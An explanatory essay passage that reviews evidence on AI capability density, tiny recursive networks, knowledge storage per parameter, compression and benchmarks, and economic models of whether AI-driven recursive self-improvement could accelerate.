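Xiao and colleagues, who work at Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest, wanted to compare models of different sizes whose developers had used different data and methods. They defined the capability density of a model as

ρ = N̂ / N,

where N is its actual number of parameters and N̂ is the number that a reference model would need for the same test scores. If a model with 4 billion parameters scores as well as a reference model with 12 billion, its density is 3. They obtained N̂ in three steps:

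1. They trained six sizes of small model, from 5 million to 0.8 billion parameters, on 10 to 60 tokens per parameter. They measured the loss on the correct answers to test questions, including reasoning steps that GPT-4o had written, and fitted a scaling law to it.
2. Such small models do little better than guessing on the tests themselves. The researchers therefore used larger, well-trained models to fit an S-shaped curve that converts loss into test scores.
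3. To rate a new model, they read both curves backwards, from its score to a loss and from the loss to a number of parameters. They assumed that the reference model had trained on a trillion tokens.

They rated 29 open models on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The highest density so far rose exponentially:

ln ρ_max = 0.0073t + B,

where t is the time in days and B is a constant. Density therefore doubled every ln 2/0.0073, or about 95 days. The researchers named this the densing law.

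Their example is Mistral-7B, which came out on 27 September 2023. MiniCPM-1-2.4B matched or beat it 127 days later with about 35% of the parameters. At one doubling every 95 days, density should grow by a factor of 2.5 in that time, so a model would need 2.8 billion parameters to match Mistral-7B. MiniCPM was slightly ahead of that trend. After a year at this rate, a model would need about 5 billion parameters to match an earlier one with 70 billion.

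If the densing law holds, the models of 2023 were many times longer than their capability required. But people found the better data and methods that let shorter models match them, so the law doesn't show that a model can make these improvements to itself.

### Objections to the densing law

In *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*, a critique of a later paper on model size, Benjamin and Lawrence call the densing law very suspect. They object to using tiny in-house models as the reference, and ask whether density rises only because developers put more and more computation into small models.

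The C4 coefficients allow a rough estimate of how much longer training raises density. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens has a predicted loss of 2.070. A model trained on one trillion tokens would need about 24 billion parameters to reach the same loss, so the extra text alone gives the smaller model a density of 3. By the same calculation, the first Llama models, trained on at most 1.4 trillion tokens, should have had densities of 1 or a little more. But Xiao and colleagues put them below 0.1, and the best models of 2024 at about 3. Longer training can explain a factor of two or three in this thirtyfold rise. The rest must come from better text and methods, or from measurement errors.

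Contamination is one likely source of error. If the training text contains test questions or close copies of them, scores rise without any increase in general ability. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge the problem and exclude models with extra training on instructions, but some developers mix instruction data into the main training text. BestHub's *Two‑Year‑Old Chinese Forecast Gains Global Consensus* reports that the trend fitted slightly better on a version of one test filtered for contamination. That article is a condensed news summary that gives no details, and a trend that fits better could still have a different doubling time.

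Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one, poses another problem because the density calculation counts only the small model's parameters. Google distilled Gemma-2-9B from a model with 27 billion parameters, which had to be trained first, and Gemma-2-9B has a higher density than that larger model. All the other pruned or distilled models that Xiao and colleagues examined had lower densities than their originals, though, perhaps because their developers hadn't trained them for long enough.

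A small model can also make up for its size by reasoning for longer. If it has half as many parameters as another but writes four times as many tokens before answering, it does about twice as much computation. Xiao and colleagues avoided this effect by testing only base models, which have no special training in long reasoning. They suggest that a future version of density should count operations per answer instead of parameters.

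Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested the law on newer open models, with release dates up to June 2026. Li took scores that developers had published and estimated how fast they rose among models of the same size:

| Test | Models | Points gained per month at the same size |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 25 | 0.82 |
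| MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects) | 30 | 0.58 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.03 |

Models of a given size have kept improving on tests that demand reasoning, by about 24 points a year on GPQA Diamond. Developers reported these scores themselves, and contamination, distillation and longer reasoning may all have contributed to the gains. Performance on short factual questions has hardly improved.

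### A network with seven million parameters

On narrow tasks, very small networks have beaten language models thousands of times their size. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters in two layers. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the paper won first place among that year's papers on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle gives two or three examples of a transformation, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

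The network receives the question x, a first answer y and a list of numbers z that serves as scratch paper. It updates z six times, then uses z to revise y. Three such rounds make up one improvement step, and the network takes up to 16 steps. Every update uses the same two layers, so the network performs the calculations of a very deep network while storing the parameters of only two layers.

| Model | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
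|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | undisclosed | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4, with reasoning | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |

Frontier models have since gone far beyond these scores. The ARC Prize Foundation (July 2026), in *Claude Opus 5*, reports 97.5% for that model on ARC-AGI-1. (Jolicoeur-Martineau used the public evaluation puzzles, so the two results may not be strictly comparable.)

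The figure of 7 million also leaves out much of what the small network needs. Jolicoeur-Martineau made 1,000 variants of every puzzle by permuting colours and rotating, reflecting or shifting the grids. Each variant has its own embedding, a list of 512 numbers that the network learns during training. The embeddings for the 800 puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 contain about 410 million numbers, nearly 60 times the stated parameter count. The network can learn an embedding only from that puzzle's examples, so it has to train on examples from the puzzles it will be tested on. Training took around three days on four H100 graphics processors.

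Answering a puzzle takes a lot of computation too. The network solves all 1,000 variants of the puzzle and submits the most common answers. Each variant takes 16 improvement steps of 21 passes through the layers, for a total of 336,000 passes. On a 900-cell grid, these passes take roughly 4 × 10¹⁵ operations, counting two per parameter for each cell. A mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion parameters per token could write more than 50,000 tokens with the same amount of computation.

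The network is also specialized. A 5-million-parameter version solved 87.4% of a set of extremely hard Sudokus after training on only 1,000, while DeepSeek R1 solved none. The same design, with 19 million parameters because of the larger grids, solved no mazes. Doubling the layers from two to four, with fewer repetitions to keep the computation about the same, reduced the Sudoku score to 79.5%. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that larger networks overfit, memorizing a small training set instead of learning the rule. The rules of Sudoku are short, so a better solver needs more computation steps rather than more parameters.

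### Bits stored per parameter

Nobody can work out a university's founding year by reasoning alone. There are perhaps 500 plausible years, so a model has to store about 9 bits for each university, even if it already encodes the range.

*Physics of Language Models* measured how many such bits fit into a model. The researchers used artificial facts because with real ones they couldn't have known how much information the training text contained. Models stored at most about 2 bits per parameter, so a founding year takes up four or five parameters. A model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, which the researchers estimate is more than the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

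Other estimates differ from the figure of 2 bits per parameter. Li mentions a later estimate of 3.6 bits by John Morris and colleagues, who used a different method, and Benjamin and Lawrence give 1.4 bits for mixture-of-experts models. A model with 8-bit parameters can't store more than 8 bits in each. Whichever estimate is right, the number of arbitrary facts a model can hold grows in proportion to its size.

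To test this on real models, Li wrote 1,400 factual questions in seven grades of obscurity. The easiest cover facts like the capital of Portugal. Harder ones cover the founding year of a little-known institution, or the research field of a computer scientist with few citations. Li put the questions to 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Scores rose by about 16 percentage points with every tenfold increase in size, and size explained 91% of the variation in scores. The gain per parameter shrinks because each additional fact tends to be rarer in the training text than the ones before it.

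For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores, while the number used per token explained 41%. Benjamin and Lawrence think the difference is partly an artefact, since most of these models use between 10 and 40 billion parameters per token, a range too narrow to explain much of the variation. But they agree that a model with 600 billion parameters in total has the factual recall of a dense model of that size.

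The densing law does not hold on these questions. It predicts that scores at a given size should have risen by about 1.3 points a month, but among 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, they rose by 0.13, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Longer reasoning also helped little. In 30 comparisons of the same model with and without it, reasoning added 2.3 points on average, and nothing on the most obscure questions. Reasoning can help a model retrieve a fact stored in its weights, but can't supply a missing one.

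Li's selection of questions favours this conclusion to some extent. Li used six models of increasing size and strength to determine how hard each question was, and discarded questions that a weaker model answered correctly and a stronger one got wrong. Some of the correlation with size is therefore built in. SimpleQA, which Li didn't design, gives similar results, though for only ten models.

Benjamin and Lawrence checked the first version of the paper and found that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. The relation between size and recall remained after their corrections, as did the lack of improvement over time, but Li's estimates for models whose sizes are secret did not hold up. The corrections reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion, which Benjamin and Lawrence regard as a sign that the method is unreliable rather than as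 a better estimate. Li's revised version gives 4.7 trillion, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

For arbitrary facts, greater capability does require greater length. A model that looks facts up in a database can have fewer parameters, but a fair count of the system's length would have to include the database, just as it included the chess endgame tables.

### Compression and benchmark scores

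Better models also compress text better. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) compared the benchmark scores of many language models with the number of bits each needed per character of text. The relation was close to a straight line. The correlation was −0.95 for TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, −0.89 for MMLU and −0.88 for HellaSwag, a test of common sense. (The correlations are negative because better compression means fewer bits.)

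*Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) calculates bits per character as the average code length per token times the number of tokens per character. The 70-billion-parameter model in the scaling-law table has a loss of 2.025, which equals 2.92 bits per token. If a token averages four characters, that's 0.73 bits per character, and a novel of 600,000 characters compresses to about 55 kilobytes.

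The length in question is the code length of the text, −log P(x), not the length of the model that assigns the probabilities, so this result is not evidence that intelligence is a matter of description length. Decompressing the novel also requires the model, which takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. In the inequality K(x) ≤ −log P(x) + K(P), the benchmark scores track the first term on the right, while the length ceiling applies to the second.

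The two terms can even increase together. The model with 280 billion parameters, trained with the same budget, is four times as long as the smaller model and encodes the novel slightly less compactly, at 2.95 bits per token.

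## Computation as the limit on self-improvement

Description length limits what a program can do on tasks that consist of arbitrary facts. On most other tasks in the cases so far, programs improved by computing for longer, so computation is the obvious limit to consider instead. Yampolskiy, in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, argues that computation must have a limit because the speed of light and quantum noise restrict any possible hardware. He adds that we are obviously far from running out of matter to build computers with. Long before we run out, the practical limit is how much a program can improve with a given amount of computation.

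### The Levin complexity of a successor

Levin complexity, Kt, adds the base-2 logarithm of running time to program length, so it looks like the right measure for a ceiling of this kind. Suppose a program p runs for T steps, prints a successor q and halts. Kt(q) is the lowest total of length and log time among all the programs that print q, and p is one of those programs. Hence

Kt(q) ≤ l(p) + log T + c.

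The constant c covers a short routine that extracts q from the output if p prints other things as well. For a chain of successors, T is the total number of steps across all generations, and the bound also includes the K(n) bits needed to specify where the chain stops.

A thousandfold increase in computation adds only about ten bits to this bound. A machine that does 10¹⁸ steps a second would take 40,000 years to do 2¹⁰⁰ steps, so a closed system running on it could add only about 100 bits in that time, plus the constants. If greater capability required greater Levin complexity, self-improvement would be nearly as hopeless as under the length ceiling.

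AlphaZero is evidence that a program can become much more capable with little increase in description length. Its chess network played at random after one game of training and beat Stockfish after 44 million. Describing the later network takes about 25 more bits for the running time and at most about as many for the number of games, on top of roughly 8 million bits of code. In Hex, Jones found that every tenfold increase in computation added about 500 Elo points. If that rate holds over a thousandfold increase, ten more bits of running time would add 1,500 points, and the weaker player would win about one game in 5,600.

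Kt measures how long a blind search would take to find a successor, not how well the successor does its job. (Logical depth uses the running time itself, which is why Bennett's slow growth law makes depth expensive to build up.)

### What the computation pays for

A program of fixed length can use computing time to produce a better successor by storing results for reuse, training a fast network to imitate a slow search, or finding faster algorithms.

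Computing Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the two before it, is a small example of where storing results helps. A program that finds the 50th number by calling itself repeatedly for the two before it makes about 41 billion calls, because it keeps recomputing the same numbers. If it stores each number, it needs 49 additions. The change adds a line or two of code and requires space for 50 numbers. The seven-piece chess endgame tables took five months to generate and occupy 18.4 terabytes, but a program can look up any position in them in a fraction of a second.

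Storing results is worth the effort only if the same questions come up again, and stored results don't necessarily reduce the effort needed for the next improvement. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) uses the term "recursive gain" for cases where a system helps to build a successor that needs less effort for the next improvement of similar size. The endgame tables do badly by that test. The seven-piece tables are needed to build the eight-piece ones, but there are about 90 times as many positions with eight pieces as with seven.

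Training a network to imitate a search requires running many searches. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in training, using 800 simulations per move. If the games averaged 100 moves, that took about 3.5 trillion simulations. The trained network can suggest a move in a single pass, without any simulations. If this were the only gain, the network would have to choose 4.4 billion moves, as many as the program played in training, to save as many simulations as training used. The larger gain is that the next search starts from a better network.

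Finding a faster algorithm takes research, but the algorithm then saves computation in every later run. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, cite a measured example. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent built on language models, discovered algorithmic improvements that reduced the training time of language models by 1%. That would save $1 million on a $100 million training run.

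METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast, and that METR estimated each 1% speed-up took about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. A 33-fold speed-up equals about 350 such steps, or 5,600 hours of work at that rate. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026, and they made only small contributions. At METR's estimated rate, $10,000 of human work would have produced a speed-up of about 4%, though METR stresses that this rate is very uncertain.

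*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps to pick apples, taking literally the common complaint that AI only finds low-hanging fruit. Some kinds of improvement also run out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of low-level code that already uses half of a chip's capacity and so can never become more than twice as fast. Further progress on one part of a job matters little once the other parts take up most of the time. If training needs two processes of 50 hours each and an AI makes one of them 100 times faster, the total falls from 100 hours to 50.5.

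### Benthall's argument about prediction

Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argued that better algorithms alone can't produce an intelligence explosion. He started from a formula by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which the rate of growth in intelligence equals the effort put into improving it divided by "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. But if recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the rate of growth is constant and there is no intelligence explosion.

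To find out how recalcitrance behaves, Benthall looked at prediction, which he considers part of intelligence in any domain. His ideal predictor starts with a prior, a probability for every hypothesis, and updates it by Bayes' rule as data come in. It has four ways to improve:

| What improves | Limit |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the calculation | A perfect update |
| Speed of the calculation | The speed of the hardware |
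| The prior | The system can't improve it without data |
| The data | None, but the system has to get them from its environment |

A system that changes only its own code can improve its accuracy and speed, but both have hard limits. To improve further, it needs better hardware or more data, which may become harder to acquire as it improves. Benthall himself says this is "not a decisive argument".

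Even if computation limits self-improvement, the limit can be very far away. No program can carry out Solomonoff induction, the perfect update over all computable hypotheses, so there is always room for a better approximation. Hardware restricts the number of steps per second, but a better algorithm needs fewer steps. For example, retrograde analysis solved seven-piece chess endings that no plain forward search could have finished.

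The design of a neural network does much of the same job as the prior, and designs can change. A newer network design added more than 600 Elo points to AlphaGo Zero's rating. A program that can test designs against results could make such a change to its successor. In Go, the data for those tests come from the rules of the game, which weakens the objection Benthall might make that this is learning from data. His argument is much stronger for facts about the world, where Li found that models of a given size showed almost no improvement in nearly three years.

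A related objection comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how fast running time grows with the size of a problem (and has little to do with Kolmogorov complexity). The writer Ramez Naam argued that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a mind only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team, which is about 70% of the AI's own level. The essayist Gwern replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that this can't be right as it stands, since the AI could copy itself and produce a mind at 100% of its level.

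Gwern argues more broadly that the theorems mostly concern exact solutions to the worst cases of a problem, which practical work rarely needs. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is intractable in the worst case, yet by 2007 people had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest. Better methods also give better approximations, so Yampolskiy seems wrong to claim that any improvement on problems that can only be solved approximately will come from more hardware and not from more intelligence.

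Gwern also argues that small advantages add up. Based on Elo ratings, the 2016 version of the chess engine Komodo would have won about 94% of games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and 99.8% of five-game matches. An AI could also buy more computers and run many copies of itself, whereas Naam's model holds computing power fixed.

These arguments make it implausible that complexity theory sets a low ceiling on AI. They don't establish how fast an AI could improve, and Gwern concedes that establishing a limit on AI would take a much more detailed analysis, from computing resources to results on real tasks. Economists have since attempted part of that analysis.

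### Can researchers replace computing power?

AI research needs people or programs to think of ideas and computers to test them. If a developer had a million automated researchers but no more chips, would research speed up? Whitfill and Wu describe research effort by a standard formula from economics:

F = (γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

K is the computing power available for research, L is the amount of labour, γ is a weight between 0 and 1, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily computing power and labour can replace each other. Suppose K and L both start at 1 and have equal weight, and labour then increases a thousandfold. If σ is 2, research effort rises from 1 to 266. If σ is 0.5, it rises to just under 2, and no amount of additional labour could raise it above 2.

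They estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, so if σ is high, firms should have bought far more computing power per employee. Using 27 observations, each for one firm in one year, they found a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. This suggests that researchers can largely make up for a shortage of chips.

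Changing one assumption reversed the answer. Some ideas can only be tested on models close to the size of the largest ones, so progress may depend on the number of such experiments rather than on raw computing power. Each experiment takes more computing power as models grow. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ was −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments. More efficient algorithms wouldn't help, because they reduce the computing power needed for the experiments and for the largest training runs in the same proportion.

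The data don't show which of the two versions is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for the computing used in research, so they relied on one news report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that every firm in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90% of the computing for research and development and final training runs took 10%. The definitions may differ, but Whitfill and Wu warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed much over time.

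Tasks that only people can do may be another bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the limit on research capacity when AI can do a share α of the tasks and has unlimited computing power:

L / (1−α)^(1/(1−σ))

Here L is human labour, and σ, which must be below 1, measures how easily work on one task can replace work on another. If σ is 0.5 and AI can do 90% of the tasks, capacity can't exceed 100 times L. If AI can do 99% of them, the limit is 10,000 times L, so the last few tasks left to humans matter a great deal.

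### Whether the loop is strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep speeding up without any growth in chips or human staff. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It requires that

(return to research) × (research gain from capability) × (capability gain from algorithms) > 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level. The economists assumed that both triple every year, which makes the return 1. For capability they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A tenfold increase in training computation adds about 15 points, which makes the last factor about 6.5 in the formula's units. The middle factor must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or 0.15,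 so each additional ECI point has to make research about 15% more productive.

There is hardly any direct evidence for the middle factor. As a rough guide, the economists note that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, since the sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09. The economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and labour is only one part of research, so the true gain was probably smaller. But they expect it to be rising.

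The 15% threshold depends on how fast algorithms are improving, and estimates of that rate vary widely. All the rates in the table come from the survey by Cunningham and colleagues except the factor of 6.3, which is equivalent to the doubling every 4.5 months used in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Pretraining is the main training run on text. The last column applies the economists' formula to each rate, with everything else unchanged.

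| Year of estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Research gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Pretraining of small models | 1.5 times | 42% |
| 2025 | Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5 times | 18% |
| 2024 | Pretraining | 3 times | 15% |
| 2025 | All stages of training | 3.5 times | 13% |
| 2025 | All software improvements | 6.3 times | 9% |
| 2026 | All stages of training | 10 times | 7% |

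With the highest estimate, the rough figure of 9% would already exceed the threshold. However, research effort may be growing faster than the formula assumes, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

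The first two rows of the table point to a deeper problem. If some algorithms work well only in large models, better algorithms are of little use without more chips. The economists illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability is training computation (T) multiplied by either T or algorithmic efficiency (A), whichever is smaller. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Doubling A alone leaves capability unchanged, while doubling both raises it to 40,000. But researchers may have found algorithms that need large models only because they expected more chips every year. With a fixed supply, they might have looked for different ones.

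Chan and colleagues consider what would happen once AI did all AI research. Their main quantity, r, also measures the return to research, but with labour as the only input. If r is 1.5, software improves by 15% a year when research labour grows by 10% a year. With full automation, better software means more or better researchers, so progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below.

They cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI. The 90% intervals are wide, and two of the three extend below 1, one to 0.38. Using the average central estimate and assuming no other bottlenecks, they calculate that each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today. Computing power was also growing rapidly in the years the estimates cover, so some of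 the gains attributed to software may have come from chips. Chan and colleagues add that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches computational and physical limits, but nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

### Facts that need an experiment

A self-improving program has to learn some facts by observation, such as how a hidden coin landed or whether a new drug damages the liver in some patients, because no amount of computing can reveal them. If observation is slow, it could slow the whole process of self-improvement.

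For AI research, the delay may be modest. A training run with fixed code, data and random seed is a computation, and so is a test of the finished model on a mathematics problem. Getting the result takes chips and time but no new bits from outside, even if the result surprises everyone. Chan and colleagues expect AI agents to test many changes quickly this way. They also note that large training runs can take three months or more, which allows at most four in a row per year. Further training of an existing model could shorten the wait, but they don't know by how much.

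The supply of text about the world is less certain. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, synthetic problems with automatically checked answers can replace some of this data. Progress in biology may have to wait for feedback from the real world, which is slower and more expensive.

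Better reasoning can reduce the number of experiments needed. An experiment with two possible outcomes supplies at most one bit of information, so finding the correct one of 1,000 equally likely hypotheses takes about ten experiments if each rules out half of the remaining hypotheses. Testing the hypotheses one at a time could take 999. A more intelligent researcher can get closer to ten but not, on average, much below it.

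Faster thinking does not shorten experiments. If a drug takes one year to design and four years to test, an AI that designs it instantly reduces the total from five years to four. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. They think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term, with rapid progress in software and mathematics and slow progress in messier fields.
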